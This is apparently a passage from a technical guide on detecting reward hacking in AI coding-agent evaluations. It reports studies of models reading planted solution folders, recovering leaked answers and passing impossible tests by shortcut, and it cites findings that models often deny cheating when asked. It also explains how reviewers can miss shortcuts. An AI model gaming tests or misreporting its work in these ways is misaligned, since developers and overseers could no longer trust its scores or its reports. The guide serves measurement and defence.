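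A simple rule did better on this one fault. It compared whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred, and it caught all 11 cases. But it missed 25 others in which the task called for a change and the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. A developer who uses a grading model to supply the training reward for this kind of agent therefore still needs the comparison of stored records described earlier.

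### How common shortcuts are now

Shortcuts remain common in some tests of recent models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learn to do this in training environments that do leak answers. This is plausible, but tests run after training can't show when the behavior began.

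*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted a leak in each of 89 terminal tasks by adding a folder with the reference solution and the tests, along with a note saying what the folder contained. File monitors recorded whether an agent opened the solution or the tests. The table shows the share of completed runs in which it did.

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
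|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

These rates are a lower limit on all shortcuts, because the monitors can't detect shortcuts that don't involve the folder. An agent may also open a file and still do the work, so the rates don't measure undeserved passes. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

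Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, published a test of newer models in December. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's announcement lists a slightly different set of OpenAI and Anthropic models, with rates from 0.7% to 9.5%. The figures probably average repeated runs, because with one run per scenario, a single case in 25 would already give a rate of 4%.

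The 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 come from tests that offer different opportunities for shortcuts and count different events, so they don't show that the newer model takes a quarter as many. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models on two other tests and found that the rates varied widely. In ImpossibleBench, where each task's tests contradict its description and only a shortcut can pass, the models took one on 78% to 100% of tasks. In EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, the same models did so at most 2% of the time. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 taking shortcuts most often of the four in the planted-folder test and least often in ImpossibleBench.

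Some shortcut rates describe the tasks rather than the models. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three models were told to look for shortcuts in 1,860 terminal tasks and found at least one in 409 of them (22%). This rate helps in judging a set of training tasks, but it doesn't show how often a model would take a shortcut without being told to. Definitions of a shortcut also vary. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) includes skipping a verification step, which would fall under checking less in the table at the start of this section.

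Britain's AI Security Institute found that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on its ability, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Published cheating rates therefore can't replace measuring the run in question. Training could raise or lower the rate, so the developer has to examine the model both before and after training.

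### Reviewing passing attempts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, has reviewed transcripts in this way. On 40 security tasks, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had passed by finding a solution online, and one for OpenAI's o3. To judge a training run, the developer needs to review both models:

1. Run both models on the same tasks with the same tools and limits, and save the complete record of each attempt.
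2. Draw a random sample of passing attempts from each model, including attempts at tasks that only one model passed.
3. Remove anything that identifies the model, and mix the two samples.
4. Have two people read each attempt up to the submission and label it separately.
5. Settle the disagreements, count every pass by shortcut as zero, and recalculate the gain.

The sample should include tasks that only the trained model passes, because these are often hard, and Roth and colleagues found more shortcuts on harder tasks. They also found that half of the first shortcuts came in the first quarter of the run, so someone who reads only the last few steps before the submission would miss most of these early shortcuts.

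Before they start, the readers need a written definition that covers, for example, whether the task permits reading the repository's history. Im's two readers agreed in 84% of conversations on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed the policy. After they adopted a narrower definition of compliance, agreement on the policy question rose to 74%, though much of that could be chance. They disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 conversations, and settled each case in a meeting and wrote down the reason. Im kept the original labels, so others can check whether the conclusions depend on those decisions.

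A grading model can help with a larger sample. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that one was very good at detecting clear cases in programming problems, and that held-out tests added little. Im's results suggest that this may not hold for faults that depend on a policy, so people should read everything the model flags and a random sample of the rest.

Write p for a model's score and h for the share of its passes that came from shortcuts. With 0 for the earlier model and 1 for the trained one,

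corrected gain = p₁ × (1 − h₁) − p₀ × (1 − h₀).

Suppose readers in the invented run examined 100 passing submissions from each model and found that 4 of the earlier model's and 12 of the trained model's used shortcuts. Counting shortcuts as failures would lower the earlier model's score from 0.250 to 0.240 and the trained model's from 0.408 to 0.359, so the gain would fall from 0.158 to 0.119. Reading a sample instead of every pass would add a standard error of about 0.014 to the gain.

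The number of shortcuts needed to cancel the gain depends on which gain is being considered. The last column of the table assumes that the earlier model took no shortcuts.

| Invented example | Earlier model | Trained model | Shortcuts that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted work that passes | 0.250 | 0.408 | 39% of the trained model's passes |
| All work that passes, including unfinished attempts | 0.350 | 0.420 | 17% |
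| Work that also passes the hidden check | 0.315 | 0.336 | 6% |

For the bottom row, the readers should sample only work that passed the hidden check, or the calculation will subtract some bad passes twice. Even if they found no shortcuts in 50 of the trained model's attempts, the true rate could still be almost 6%. They would have to read at least 50 to rule out shortcuts as the whole explanation for the smallest gain.

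The corrected score, which counts shortcuts as zero, measures how much the model solved honestly but may understate how much it could have solved. The model might have solved the affected tasks honestly if it had not found the answers. Rerunning those tasks with the leak closed would test this.

### What readers can miss

A transcript may be incomplete. In one of Im's conversations, an automatic safeguard kept rejecting a valid change to an order because its copy of the record stopped at 800 characters, and the order's status came at character 950. Im later found a similar cut in the material prepared for the human readers and corrected it before they began. A program that the model writes can also open a file without displaying its contents, so file access is worth recording separately, as Roth and colleagues did.

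Other undeserved passes don't show up in the transcript. A model may remember a published fix from its original training and submit it after a few ordinary-looking steps. If the grader mistakenly applies the reference patch, the transcript will show an honest attempt, and only a reader who also inspects the submitted patch can tell that it should have failed. The empty submission recommended earlier would expose this grading fault more quickly.

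Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that when researchers asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models often failed to admit to them, and called them wrong in fewer than half of cases. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, which may sometimes have been a misunderstanding.

A sample of passing attempts also leaves out shortcuts that failed. In Gui's environment, a model could search repeatedly for the answer without finding it, and none of those searches would have led to a pass. The same habit could produce undeserved passes in an environment that leaked the answer. The readers also need a sample of failed attempts from both models to learn whether training strengthened the habit.
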